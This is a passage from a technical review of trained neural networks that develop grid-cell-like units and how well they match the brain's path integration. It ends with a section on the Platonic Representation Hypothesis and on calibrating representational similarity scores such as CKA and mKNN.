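A wave satisfies this condition if the code contains both its cosine and its sine. After a step Δx, the pair (cos kx, sin kx) becomes (cos k(x + Δx), sin k(x + Δx)), which is the old pair rotated by kΔx, an angle that does not depend on x. Conversely, any code that satisfies the condition must consist of such pairs, possibly with a constant. Steps commute, so their matrices also commute and can be broken down into independent parts. Bounded activity rules out any part that grows or shrinks as the animal moves.

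Each wave therefore takes up two dimensions of activity, and N neurons can represent a constant and at most (N − 1)/2 waves. A basic hexagonal lattice has three waves, so with the constant it needs seven dimensions. For a Gaussian place field 12 cm wide in a room 2.2 m across with joined edges, about 50 waves have at least 2 per cent of the field's peak power, so an accurate place code that obeys the rule needs about 100 neurons. A lattice suits a network with few neurons better than a place code does.

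The condition alone does not make a code informative, since constant activity satisfies it. Dorrell and colleagues therefore added a loss for distinguishing positions, and its form determines the number of modules. A linear loss depends on the dot product of the activities at two positions. For vectors of length 1, this is the same as depending on the squared distance between them, so an increase in squared distance earns the same reward however far apart the codes already are. The nonlinear alternative, which training minimises, is

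L = mean[χ(x, x′) · exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²/2σ²)]

where χ sets how much it matters to tell the two positions apart. Let σ be 0.3. Increasing a neural distance from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the exponential by 0.47. Increasing it from 0.9 to 1.04 adds the same amount to the squared distance but lowers the exponential by less than 0.01. The reward is about 55 times smaller because the codes were already easy to tell apart.

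The difference between the linear and nonlinear losses explains why the network forms multiple modules. A single module has identical activity at positions one lattice spacing apart. Under a linear loss, the network can compensate for this ambiguity by pushing the codes for other positions further apart. Under the nonlinear loss, doing so helps very little, and the best use of additional neurons is to form a second lattice with a different spacing, so that positions with identical activity in the first module have different activity in the second.

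Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, the critics who ran the 2022 sweep, used a similar loss in a recurrent network in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023). They drew on coding theory, dynamical systems, function optimization and supervised deep learning. Their network receives velocities and has no position output, and its loss combines four terms.

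- Separation uses the exponential above to push apart the codes of distant positions.
- Invariance penalizes ‖g − g′‖² when two routes lead to the same position. The training data supply such routes by taking the same steps in different orders.
- Capacity is −‖mean of g‖², which draws the codes into a small region.
- Conformality penalizes variation in ‖Δg‖/‖Δx‖.

The units are nonnegative and the activity vector has length 1. The separation term penalizes constant activity, which would satisfy the other three terms perfectly. The invariance term penalizes giving a place a new code on every visit. The capacity term favors codes that take up little space, which discourages using a separate unit for every place. Training produced several modules, each with aligned lattices, even though the units were not divided into blocks beforehand.

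### Which code is best under which conditions

Dorrell and Whittington combine these results into a general account. They numerically optimised a nonnegative code of length 1 under each combination of conditions. "Few" neurons means fewer neurons than positions to distinguish.

| Loss | Path integration required | Neurons | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | no | few | place cells |
| Linear | yes | few | one grid module |
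| Nonlinear | no | few | cells with several fields at random positions |
| Nonlinear | yes | few | several grid modules |
| Either | either | many | place cells |

On the account in the third row, grid cells are the most efficient code for position only among codes that support path integration, not among all codes, as is commonly thought. All the cells in a module have the same lattice, so the module's activity is the same at positions one lattice period apart. Randomly placed fields distinguish positions better, but they have no simple update rule.

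The table does not cover every model. The linear losses in its first two rows treat nearby positions as similar and distant ones as dissimilar. Place-cell targets with an inhibitory surround differ from this, and they can produce hexagons without path integration. The table also uses the strict matrix rule, whereas most trained networks receive velocity as an ordinary input. Dorrell and Whittington write that networks trained for accuracy and path integration under biological constraints "robustly learn grid cells", but that it is unclear exactly which constraints are necessary, especially for standard networks.

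The condition on the number of neurons also needs more justification if the account is to explain the brain. At a resolution of 5 cm, a room 2.2 m across has 1,936 positions, and Dorrell and Whittington say a rat has tens of thousands of grid cells. With 20,000 cells, neurons would be scarce only if the code had to cover more than 50 square metres or if noise required many cells for each position. Both are plausible for a wild animal, but the table does not show that either is true.

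One of the eLife reviewers objected that Dorrell and Whittington misrepresent a rival account, Rebecca and colleagues' *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing is explained by a neural sequence*, in which grid cells encode an animal's path as a sequence of active cells. Dorrell and Whittington criticise the account for relying on cells that are either on or off and for having difficulty with multiple modules. The reviewer seems right about the first criticism, because Rebecca and colleagues state that the model also works with graded firing rates or spike timing. They also allow modules to integrate velocity at different scales, but this doesn't explain why an animal should have several scales, so the second criticism still has some force. Another reviewer's objection, that modellers tune parameters until grid cells appear, applies to most of the models in the review.

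### A network that predicts its next sensation

Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, removed spatial targets altogether. Their network has to predict what a simulated animal will sense next. It receives 1,024 sensory signals, some of them masked at random, together with the animal's speed and rotation. The loss is the squared error of the prediction:

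L = Σₜ ‖ôₜ − oₜ₊₁‖²

where ô is the network's output and o the true observation.

Half of the 2,048 units receive these inputs and produce the prediction. The other half receive input only from other units, and contained most of the grid-like units. The network follows Dale's law, the rule that each neuron is either excitatory or inhibitory. Eighty per cent of its units can only excite others, and 20 per cent can only inhibit them. The network also adds noise that grows with a unit's activity, and it sets every unit's bias (the constant added to its input) to zero.

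Wang and colleagues' targets are sensory signals, each made by smoothing random noise across the room with widths of 6 to 12 cm. Away from the walls, each signal is a sum of Gaussian bumps with random weights, which amounts to a random mixture of Gaussian place cells. The similarity of two positions therefore depends only on the distance between them. But the task contains no place cells with a surround, and Gaussian place cells had not produced lattices in the earlier sweeps. If the hexagons are genuine, something else in the network must produce them.

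Wang and colleagues report the following counts.

| Condition | Threshold | Grid-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 0.3 | 58 |
| Ten seeds, mean ± standard deviation | 0.3 | 30.0 ± 19.2 |
| Main run, lower threshold | 0.1 | 542 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.3 | 3 |
| With a learnable bias | 0.3 | 0 |

The main run has almost twice as many grid-like units as the average run, where about 1.5 per cent of units are grid-like. The number of place-like units varies much less between runs, with a mean of 299.4 and a standard deviation of 4.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that the grid counts vary partly because the classification is sensitive. The ninefold increase in grid-like units at the lower threshold supports this, and shows that the number of grid cells in the network depends largely on the choice of threshold.

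Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that the two kinds of code coexist across 1,000 training configurations. These cover ten levels each of noise, masking and activity decay rate, with one seed per combination. They used the threshold of 0.1 for this sweep. In a ring that mixes a six-peak and a two-peak wave, the six-peak wave needs only 37 per cent of the variance to pass 0.1, compared with 43 per cent to pass 0.3. They also found that grid-like patterns did not emerge at high levels of masking, so fewer than 1,000 of the configurations produced grids.

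The sweep does not include the main model either. It covers noise levels from 0 to 0.45, but the main model's default is 0.8. Grid-like patterns were more common at higher noise, so 0.8 may work better than any level in the sweep, but the sweep can't show how stable the result is at that level. The length of training is also unclear, because the main text gives 20,000 steps and the supplement gives 200,000.

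Some evidence does favour real lattices. The average spacing of 25.6 cm leaves room for about 85 fields, and that many fields are much less likely to look hexagonal by chance than five or six are. The autocorrelogram averaged over all the grid-like units also has six distinct peaks, which would blur into a ring if each unit had its own random orientation. Wang and colleagues do not report a comparison with filtered noise of the same smoothness, which would show how many units pass each threshold by chance.

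The effects of Dale's law and the fixed bias are also less certain than they appear from the counts, because the paper gives only one count for each change and no average over seeds. Among ten networks with unchanged settings, the standard deviation was 19.2, so a count of 3 is only 1.4 standard deviations below the mean and a count of 0 only 1.6. However, Wang and colleagues describe irregular and striped maps in the network without Dale's law, which makes a real effect more plausible. Training each version with ten seeds would settle whether the effects are real.

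The network still had grid-like units without the motion input. Consecutive observations indicate how the animal has moved, so the network may still integrate movement in some form. But it forms only one module, even though no term in its loss fixes the number of modules.

### Models built to find a known answer

Everyone who designed these networks knew what a grid cell looks like. Wang and colleagues describe part of their search. They first connected a network known to develop place cells to a second population that received motion signals, and found stripes and irregular fields but no triangular lattices. They then gave both kinds of input to the same units, imposed Dale's law, fixed the biases and changed the motion signals. In an earlier model, *REMI* (2025), the same five researchers had supplied the grid cells by training a network on simulated grid-cell activity.

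Such a search is legitimate, but it weakens the evidence that agreement among the models provides. If modellers revise their designs until lattices appear before publishing, nearly all published models will have lattices, whether or not their assumptions hold in the brain. Ten such models would then support the claim that hexagons are the natural solution hardly more than one would. Each model does show that its constraints can produce lattices in at least one implementation, but this is much weaker than showing that they do so reliably.

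Dorrell and Whittington see the variety of models as a strength. Researchers have expressed accuracy, path integration and biological limits in different ways and still obtained grid cells, which suggests that the result does not depend on arbitrary details. However, the models are closely related, which weakens this evidence. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two that derive several aligned modules as the best solution, and both use the nonlinear loss that Dorrell and colleagues proposed. Xu, Song and colleagues took their distance term from earlier conformal models and compared it with capacity penalties from two other models. Xue-Xin Wei co-authored both the 2018 paper with Cueva and the conformal-normalization paper.

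Results that the modellers did not select for are more informative. Dorrell and colleagues' loss predicts small angles between the orientations of successive modules, and Dorrell and Whittington cite two sets of measurements that agree. One set was public before the model, but the other dates from 2025. Wang and colleagues predict that place cells will keep their firing positions when an experimenter turns an open room into a maze of narrow corridors, even as the grid pattern breaks up. The breakup was already known from experiments with rats. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues describe the simulated breakup as occurring "without retraining", but according to their methods the network kept training for 100,000 updates in each environment.

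The distance-preserving and place-cell models produced aligned lattices only with path integration. The failures without it are also evidence, because they occurred despite a search for success, and aligned lattices would have made any of these models more convincing. The comparison changes one component at a time and gives the same result in more than one family of models. It is better evidence that path integration explains why units in a module share an orientation than that it explains why their firing patterns are hexagonal.

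## Does a match with grid cells show that a network computes as the brain does?

A network whose units have the same maps as grid cells may still compute its position differently from the brain. Some researchers study this by analyzing trained networks to find the units that keep track of position, and others by testing how well a network's activity predicts recordings from animals.

### How an attractor network moves its bump

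Theorists first developed continuous attractor models to explain how animals keep track of heading. In the simplest version, neurons form a ring, with one neuron for each direction the animal can face. Each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits neurons further round, so activity settles into a single bump that stays in place without input. Two other populations, one for left turns and one for right, respond to combinations of heading and turning. Their connections are shifted slightly round the ring in the direction of the turn, so when the animal turns left, the left-turn population becomes more active and moves the bump left. According to Dorrell and Whittington, theorists proposed such circuits in the 1990s and experimenters later confirmed them, most clearly in the fruit fly.

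To represent position, the model replaces the ring with a sheet of neurons. The sheet is finite but has to represent unlimited space, so the model joins its opposite edges to form a torus. The bump then returns to its starting point each time the animal travels one lattice spacing. One model used a repeating code of this kind before anyone discovered grid cells, but its lattice was square.

Sorscher and colleagues give an approximate formula for the push that each neuron receives as the animal moves:

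Δᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ (mⱼ · v)

Here v is the animal's velocity, mⱼ holds the weights through which neuron j receives it, sⱼ measures how strongly neuron j responds to a small increase in input, and Jᵢⱼ is the connection from j to i. In many hand-built models, the neurons fall into four groups whose connections are shifted in four different directions. When the animal runs east, mⱼ · v is positive for the group whose connections are shifted east, so the neurons just ahead of the bump gain input, those just behind it lose input, and the bump moves east.

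An attractor network can work without perfect wiring. Si, Romani and Tsodyks (2014) built one from cells tuned to both position and velocity, and it still path-integrated after they randomly perturbed its recurrent connections.

Attractor models also made predictions that experiments later confirmed. If connections among the cells hold the bump together, two cells that fire together in one room should also fire together in every other room and during sleep. Schaeffer and colleagues list this stability as a confirmed prediction, along with the torus and a grid-like arrangement of cells across the surface of the cortex. In the mice that Peng and colleagues studied, the relations between cells persisted even as the lattices disappeared.

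The torus also appears when an animal runs in place. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* analysed grid cells in a head-fixed mouse running on a wheel and found that the activity moved mostly in one direction along the torus. The mouse's location and its relation to any landmarks did not change, so its own running must have driven this movement along the torus. *Topological decoding of grid cell activity* (2025) reconstructed short paths through a room from one module's torus alone, apart from an overall shift, rotation or stretch. One module therefore carries enough information for path integration over short distances, although this does not prove the brain uses that information.

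The most direct evidence on mechanism is the shifted wiring between pure and conjunctive grid cells, which researchers estimated from the relative timing of spikes. Interventions are harder to interpret. One experiment removed a type of glutamate receptor from the region in mice, which disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other spatial cells intact. Dorrell and Whittington call the behavioural evidence "specific and strong". Sorscher and colleagues cite the same experiment but stress that it is difficult to disturb grid cells without affecting anything else.

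### A torus in trained networks

To remember a simulated animal's position while it stands still, a network needs activity patterns that persist without input. Sorscher and colleagues found many such patterns in a ReLU network of 4,096 units that they had trained to path-integrate. In a six-dimensional subspace, the patterns lay on a torus. The same analysis of filtered noise produced no torus. A separate topological test in the full activity space also identified a torus, as in the recordings from rats.

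The match was not exact. As the simulated animal crossed the room, the activity of all 4,096 units returned only approximately to its earlier values. It came much closer to them when Sorscher and colleagues considered only units with high grid scores.

They then compared the wiring with that of a hand-built attractor network. They placed each unit on an imaginary sheet according to the phase of its map along three directions, because trained units have no natural order. Averaged over all units, the connections were excitatory at short range and inhibitory further away, as in the hand-built model, but the connections of individual units showed no discernible structure. The directional leanings of the units' connections formed a single cluster centred on zero, rather than four groups leaning in different directions.

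Even so, the contributions of all the units in the formula above added up to a push in the right direction along the torus. Sorscher and colleagues conclude that the trained network follows the attractor principle only when its units are taken together.

This is good evidence of a shared geometry but weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because a sum over all the units does not show which of them move the bump. Finding a torus is not conclusive either, because any two independent cyclic quantities together form one. When the wheel-running study plotted the two cyclic coordinates of the mouse torus across an open arena, each formed stripes. A population of striped units could therefore produce the same torus as a module of grid cells.

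The same ambiguity affects newer networks. In *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy in recurrent neural networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let each unit retain part of its activity from one step to the next. They report more accurate tracking, more regular hexagons and a torus with a clearer central hole. These improvements occurred together, but this does not show that the hexagonal units do the tracking.

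### Striped units that do the integrating

Band-like units, which fire in parallel stripes, can track position in two dimensions by solving two one-dimensional problems. Suppose one set of units fires in stripes 60 cm apart, which the animal crosses at right angles when it runs east. A second set has the same spacing, but the animal crosses its stripes at right angles when it runs 60 degrees north of east. Each set forms a ring with its own bump of activity. A 15 cm step east moves the first bump a quarter of the way round its ring and the second an eighth. The difference between the two phases gives the phase of a third set of stripes, rotated by another 60 degrees. A unit that adds the three sets together and cuts off low values fires in a hexagonal lattice, even though it plays no part in updating position.

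Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*, found evidence of such an arrangement. They trained the network of Sorscher and colleagues on DoS targets in three environments of the same shape, with the simulated place cells in different random positions in each. They sorted the 4,096 units into 18 clusters. Three clusters, with 604 units in total, together formed a torus in all three environments. Most of these units were band-like. Only 56 of them were among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, whereas two randomly chosen groups of that size would share about 89.

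Schøyen and colleagues removed units ten at a time by setting all their incoming weights to zero. They repeated each experiment 30 times and measured the position error at the end of a 20-step walk. The table shows their results alongside those of a removal experiment by Sorscher and colleagues.

| Study | Units removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Schøyen and colleagues | random | error rises slowly, and the torus survives the loss of 200 units |
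| Schøyen and colleagues | high grid scores | about the same error as for random removal |
| Schøyen and colleagues | torus units | error rises faster, and path integration almost fails after the loss of 200 units |
| Sorscher and colleagues | highest grid scores | performance falls significantly |
| Sorscher and colleagues | lowest grid scores | little effect |

Schøyen and colleagues nearly abolished path integration by removing 200 torus units, less than 5 per cent of the network. When they removed grid-like units instead, the additional error stayed almost constant during the walk. Damage to the integrator should cause errors that build up with each step, while damage to the output should cause a similar error at every step. The researchers therefore suggest that the grid-like units mainly help to convert the network's position estimate into place-cell activity.

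Sorscher and colleagues concluded the opposite, that grid-like units form the core of the integrator and the irregular units help with the output. The two groups may disagree partly because Sorscher and colleagues compared removing units with high grid scores to removing units with low scores, while Schøyen and colleagues compared it to removing random units. If many low-scoring units contribute little, removing high-scoring units could hurt performance more than removing low-scoring ones but no more than removing units at random.

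That explanation may be incomplete. Stripes lack the sixfold symmetry that the grid score is meant to detect, so many band-like units probably had low scores, and removing the low-scoring units did little harm. The networks also differed, since Schøyen and colleagues trained theirs in three environments and summed each unit's grid scores across them. Running both removal procedures on the same networks and recording the error at every step would show whether the difference comes from the networks or the tests.

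Other studies also suggest that band-like units are important for path integration. Dorrell and Whittington report that Pettersen and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network to preserve distances, found that band-like units performed the integration and that the network could work without its grid-like units. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, cut the connections between groups of units to trace how information flows. Velocity signals went first to the band-like units, the band-like and grid-like units then integrated them together, and the grid-like units supplied the output. This account gives the grid-like units a larger role than Schøyen and colleagues do.

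Stripes have the advantage of needing fewer neurons. If a stable bump needs 30 neurons along each dimension, two rings need 60 and a full torus needs 900. *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer* (2026) compared simulated circuits with only band cells, only grid cells, or both. The circuit with only band cells integrated paths accurately and used neurons more efficiently than the one with only grid cells. The paper concludes that grid cells contribute by representing space rather than by integrating velocity.

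That conclusion holds for the simulated circuits, but the evidence from animals suggests the opposite. The shifted connections in rodents run between pure and conjunctive grid cells, where an integrator made of grid cells would need them. Dorrell and Whittington know of no trained network that uses conjunctive grid cells in this way. They conclude that the brain and standard trained networks seem to use "fundamentally different path-integration mechanisms", and that the discrepancy remains unexplained. The behavioural experiments are consistent with both accounts, because disrupting an animal's grid cells would make it get lost whether those cells computed its position or only passed on a position that other cells had computed.

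Which units count as the counterparts of biological grid cells can also depend on whether they are matched by tuning or by geometry. In the networks of Schøyen and colleagues, the units with high grid scores matched grid cells in tuning but formed no simple shape. The geometric match was with the band-like units, which formed a torus that persisted from one environment to another.

### Predicting recordings from animals

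Aran Nayebi and colleagues compared networks with animals in another way in 2021. They asked how well the units of a trained network could predict the rate maps of neurons in the mouse entorhinal cortex, including the many neurons that are not grid cells. For each recorded neuron, they looked for weights that made a sum of the network's rate maps match the neuron's own:

ŷ(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ rⱼ(x)

Here rⱼ(x) is the activity of network unit j at position x and ŷ(x) is the predicted firing rate. One data set had 620 cells from 12 mice, recorded in an arena a metre across and divided into 400 bins. Nayebi and colleagues fitted the weights on a random fifth of the bins and measured the correlation between predicted and actual rates in the rest. The networks had 4,096 units, so there were far more weights than the 80 bins used for fitting, and a penalty on large weights limited overfitting.

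No model can be expected to predict a neuron's activity perfectly, because recordings are noisy and animals differ. Nayebi and colleagues therefore set a benchmark by predicting each mouse's neurons from the pooled neurons of the other mice. Their best networks explained nearly as much of the variance as the other mice's neurons did.

This standard is demanding, but the method makes it easier for models to meet in several ways. The weights can combine units freely, so no single unit has to resemble any neuron. A network also isn't penalised for containing patterns that are absent from the brain, as long as its units can be combined to produce the patterns the brain does contain. Because the training bins were a random sample, about five in six test bins away from the walls touched at least one training bin. Nayebi and colleagues had also smoothed the recorded maps, so neighbouring bins had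 similar rates. A large collection of smooth maps could therefore be combined to predict the rates in many of the test bins, whatever the network that produced them had learned to do.

### Why networks with more varied activity may score higher

Schaeffer and colleagues found the result puzzling, because these networks had few grid-like units, usually a single lattice spacing and unrealistic place cells as targets. They suggested that a network's score may depend mainly on how many different patterns its activity contains. They measured this with the participation ratio:

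PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance of the network's activity along one principal component. If n components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is n. If a few components account for most of the variance, the ratio is close to the number of those components.

Suppose network A has six components with a variance of 1 each, which is enough for one basic hexagonal module. Its participation ratio is 36/6 = 6. Network B has the same six components and another 24 with a variance of 0.25 each. Its total variance is 12 and its sum of squares is 7.5, so its participation ratio is 144/7.5 = 19.2. If a recorded neuron has half its variance in the first six components and half in the other 24, the best prediction from A has a correlation of 0.71 with the neuron's map, while a prediction from B can match it exactly. B would therefore score higher even if its extra components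 had nothing to do with path integration.

To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks with the five architectures that Nayebi and colleagues had used, using five seeds for each. Architectures with a higher average participation ratio had higher published prediction scores. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that this is not yet strong evidence, because they compared only five architectures and the prediction scores came from the earlier paper's networks, not their own.

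In their 2023 response to Sorscher's group, Schaeffer and colleagues compare their result with two similar 2022 results from outside navigation. Elmoznino and Bonner related the dimensionality of image-recognition networks to how well the networks predicted activity in a visual area of the macaque brain, and Tuckute and colleagues did the same for audio networks and brain scans of human listeners. In all three cases, each doubling of effective dimensionality raised the prediction score by about the same amount.

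Dimensionality may be more than a nuisance variable in these correlations. A network may need many dimensions to handle natural images well, and the brain may need them for the same reason. Elmoznino and Bonner's title, *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, presents high dimensionality as an advantage. To distinguish these possibilities, one could compare networks that have equal dimensionality but learned different tasks. If task training still improved the predictions, dimensionality could not be the whole explanation.

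Schaeffer and colleagues also cite two results about the regression method itself. Han, Poggio and Cheung found that it performed poorly at identifying the correct network when that network was among the candidates. Canatar and colleagues developed a theory in which a model scores well if its activity has suitable spectral properties relative to the data. The theory does not assume that the model's mechanism resembles the brain's.

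Sorscher and colleagues' own regressions on 778 entorhinal neurons in rats are the clearest reason for caution about matches with grid cells. Their trained network predicted the neurons' activity almost as well as recordings from other rats did. So did the network of Banino and colleagues, whose grid scores were no better than those of noise. Sorscher and colleagues then generated random maps with the same average and the same correlations between positions as the recorded maps, but no other structure. These also predicted the neurons' activity essentially as well as recordings from another animal did.

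The random maps receive no velocity, have no memory and compute nothing, so a near-perfect score on this test is not evidence that a network path-integrates as the brain does. The test can still rule out some models. A collection of perfect hexagonal maps at several spacings scored clearly worse, which suggests that entorhinal activity is more varied than a pure grid code. The hexagonal maps' low dimensionality may also be part of the reason, since five basic hexagonal modules span only about 31 dimensions.

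Sorscher and colleagues conclude that different animals' maps share correlations but probably little other structure. The correlations in the random maps came from the recordings, whereas the trained network learned similar ones. Its success therefore shows that training can produce maps with similar statistics, but those statistics do not determine the mechanism.

### Many losses, many solutions

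Schaeffer and colleagues argue that even a perfect unit-for-unit match between a network and the brain would not show what problem the brain had solved in arriving at its code, because different losses can have the same best solution. Hexagonal units have come from losses that reward matching place cells, preserving distances, separating positions and predicting sensations. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) reports them from a different learning procedure.

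A match with grid cells supports one training loss over another only if networks trained with the first are more likely to produce it. If 90 per cent of networks trained with one loss had hexagonal units and 80 per cent of those trained with another did, finding hexagons in the brain would multiply the odds in favour of the first by only 1.125.

Conversely, one loss can have many solutions. A network trained on the loss that shaped the brain might still learn a different code, because evolution and gradient descent search in different ways and under different limits. The band-like units may be an example. Two rings of striped units and a torus of grid cells can both track position accurately, so a loss that measures only position error would be low for both.

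Additional constraints can narrow the range of solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues propose a set that might be sufficient for grid cells:

- nonnegative activity
- a path-integrating code with the same update rule everywhere
- a capacity that grows exponentially with the number of neurons
- built-in error correction
- information spread evenly across cells

Each of these can be checked in the brain independently of whether cells fire in a hexagonal pattern, so the set is more useful than a loss function chosen because it produces the right maps.

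New predictions are even better evidence if rival models disagree about them. Attractor models have already passed several such tests, and Schaeffer and colleagues want trained networks held to the same standard. One candidate comes from the networks of Schøyen and colleagues. When the simulated place cells moved to new positions, the stripes of the band-like units shifted together but rotated by less than two degrees on average. Real grid cells often shift and rotate together when place cells rearrange, although experimenters have also seen shifts without rotation when they changed the context but not the shape of the enclosure. Schøyen and colleagues attribute rotation to the head-direction signal and predict that turning this signal in an animal would also turn the grid pattern.

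When the networks had to learn 10 or 50 environments, they did not reuse a single torus, their spatial patterns became faint, and their errors stayed high for longer. Biological grid cells stay active across environments and their firing patterns shift together, so a model said to share the brain's mechanism should be able to do the same.

The most direct test would be to silence particular cell types in an animal that has to path-integrate, as Schøyen and colleagues propose. If grid cells integrate velocity, silencing them should cause errors that grow with the length of the journey. If they only pass on a position computed elsewhere, the additional error should be about the same on short and long journeys, and silencing the cells that provide their input should do more harm. But other cells might take over their function, so a small effect would not prove that the silenced cells were unimportant.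 Schøyen and colleagues suggest measuring performance repeatedly, because an error that jumps after silencing and then declines would reveal this compensation.

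## Do large models become more alike as they scale?

A network can predict recorded neurons better simply because its activity has more dimensions. The scores that researchers use to compare large models have a similar weakness, which matters for the prominent claim that vision and language models grow more alike internally as they become larger and more capable.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

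*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". On this view, events in the world produce both images and text. A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" have a common source, so a vision model and a language model that each learn enough about that source should represent it in similar ways. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall.

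The claim is about population geometry, not unit tuning. Huh and colleagues describe a model f by its kernel, a table of similarities between inputs:

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

Rotating a code leaves this table unchanged. To compare a vision model with a language model, they took captioned images from Wikipedia, computed one table from the images and another from their captions, and measured how well the two tables agreed.

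They also compared 78 vision models with one another. Models that did well on a set of standard visual tasks were more alike than weak models. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it matched the vision models, with a roughly linear relationship. The CLIP vision models matched the language models best, but their training uses captions, which pushes them towards language directly. Language models that matched a vision model more closely also scored higher on tests of common sense and mathematics. This is weak support, since anything that grows with model size will correlate with test results.

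Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might become more alike as they scale. Each additional task rules out some representations, so a model that can do many tasks has fewer to choose from. A large model is also more likely than a small one to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. A third suggested cause, as summarised in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), is that deep networks favour simple solutions, and do so more strongly as they grow.

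Training on many tasks cannot by itself explain why networks would share a geometry. The extra tasks determine what information the hidden activity must contain, but not its geometry, as Braun and colleagues showed for linear networks. Something else, such as a preference for simple solutions, must favor one of the equivalent codes.

Huh and colleagues also say what the models might be converging to. For an idealised family of learners, the similarity between two events should equal their pointwise mutual information plus a constant:

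PMI(a, b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

If red and orange each appear in 10 per cent of scenes and appear together in 3 per cent, the value is ln 3, or about 1.1. If they appeared together only as often as chance predicts, the value would be 0. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that real models reproduce a table of these values. A model with about 4,000 dimensions could do so for billions of items only if the table had an unusually simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does.

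Huh and colleagues acknowledge limits to convergence. Representations of text and images can match fully only if the text is detailed enough. The word "apple", for example, does not specify whether the fruit is red or green. A specialist system may also not need a general model of the world.

### Two similarity scores

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole tables. Let X hold one model's activities, with a row for each of the n inputs and a column for each unit, and let Y do the same for the other model. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

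CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly enlarging either code has no effect on it.

The mutual nearest neighbours score (mKNN) depends only on which inputs lie close together. For each input i, N(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to it in a given model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

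mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The two scores can disagree sharply. The table shows three toy models, each with a single unit, and that unit's activity for six words.

| Word | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| orange | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| car | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| lorry | 11 | 21 | 16 |
| cat | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| dog | 21 | 11 | 26 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in P and Q, so mKNN with k = 1 is 1. But the vehicles and the animals have swapped places. With one unit per model, CKA is the squared correlation, which is 0.25 for P and Q. P and R have the words in the same order at similar positions, so their CKA is 0.92. But in R the orange is nearer to the car than to the apple, and only the apple and the dog keep their nearest neighbours, so mKNN is 0.33.

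### Why larger models score higher by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways that model size raises similarity scores even when the models have nothing in common.

The first is width, the number of units in a layer. Any unit in one model has a small accidental correlation with any unit in the other, and CKA adds up the squares. If all units are independent with variance 1, the expected sum of squared covariances between two models of widths d₁ and d₂ is

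d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

After normalisation, the chance score is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the model's width and n is the number of inputs. It grows in proportion to d/n while d is well below n, then levels off for wider models. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models would score about 0.16 if each had 192 independent units, 0.50 with 1,024 units and 0.89 with 8,192. The units of a real model are correlated, so the relevant value of d is closer to the participation ratio than to the unit count.

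The second is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 10 layers each give 100 comparisons, and two with 32 give about 1,000. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 would average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Picking the unit with the highest grid score from a large network creates the same problem.

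The chance level of mKNN does not depend on width. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the other, so this is also the expected score. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is just under 1 per cent. Searching over layers still inflates the score, but from a much lower starting point.

### Calibration by shuffling

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues compare each score with scores from deliberately mismatched data.

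1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers, with each image matched to its own caption, and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image is matched to a random one. Use the same shuffle for all layers, recompute every score and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat the shuffle several hundred times. The resulting scores are the null distribution.
4. Sort these scores together with s and find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of them exceed. With 500 shuffles, τ is the 476th of 501 values.
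5. Rescale the score, so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

s_cal = max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

Suppose a pair of small models has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, while a pair of large models has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. The calibrated score is 0.20 for both pairs, so the apparent increase in similarity came entirely from the higher threshold.

Shuffling breaks only the link between images and captions. Each model keeps its width, the correlations among its units and the similarity between its layers, so the null distribution reflects all of these. The calibration has to include the search over layers, because when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the highest score, deeper models still scored higher. In tests on unrelated random data, the full procedure gave false positives at or below the intended rate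 of 5 per cent.

### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the image and caption comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each score, they measured the correlation between the language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
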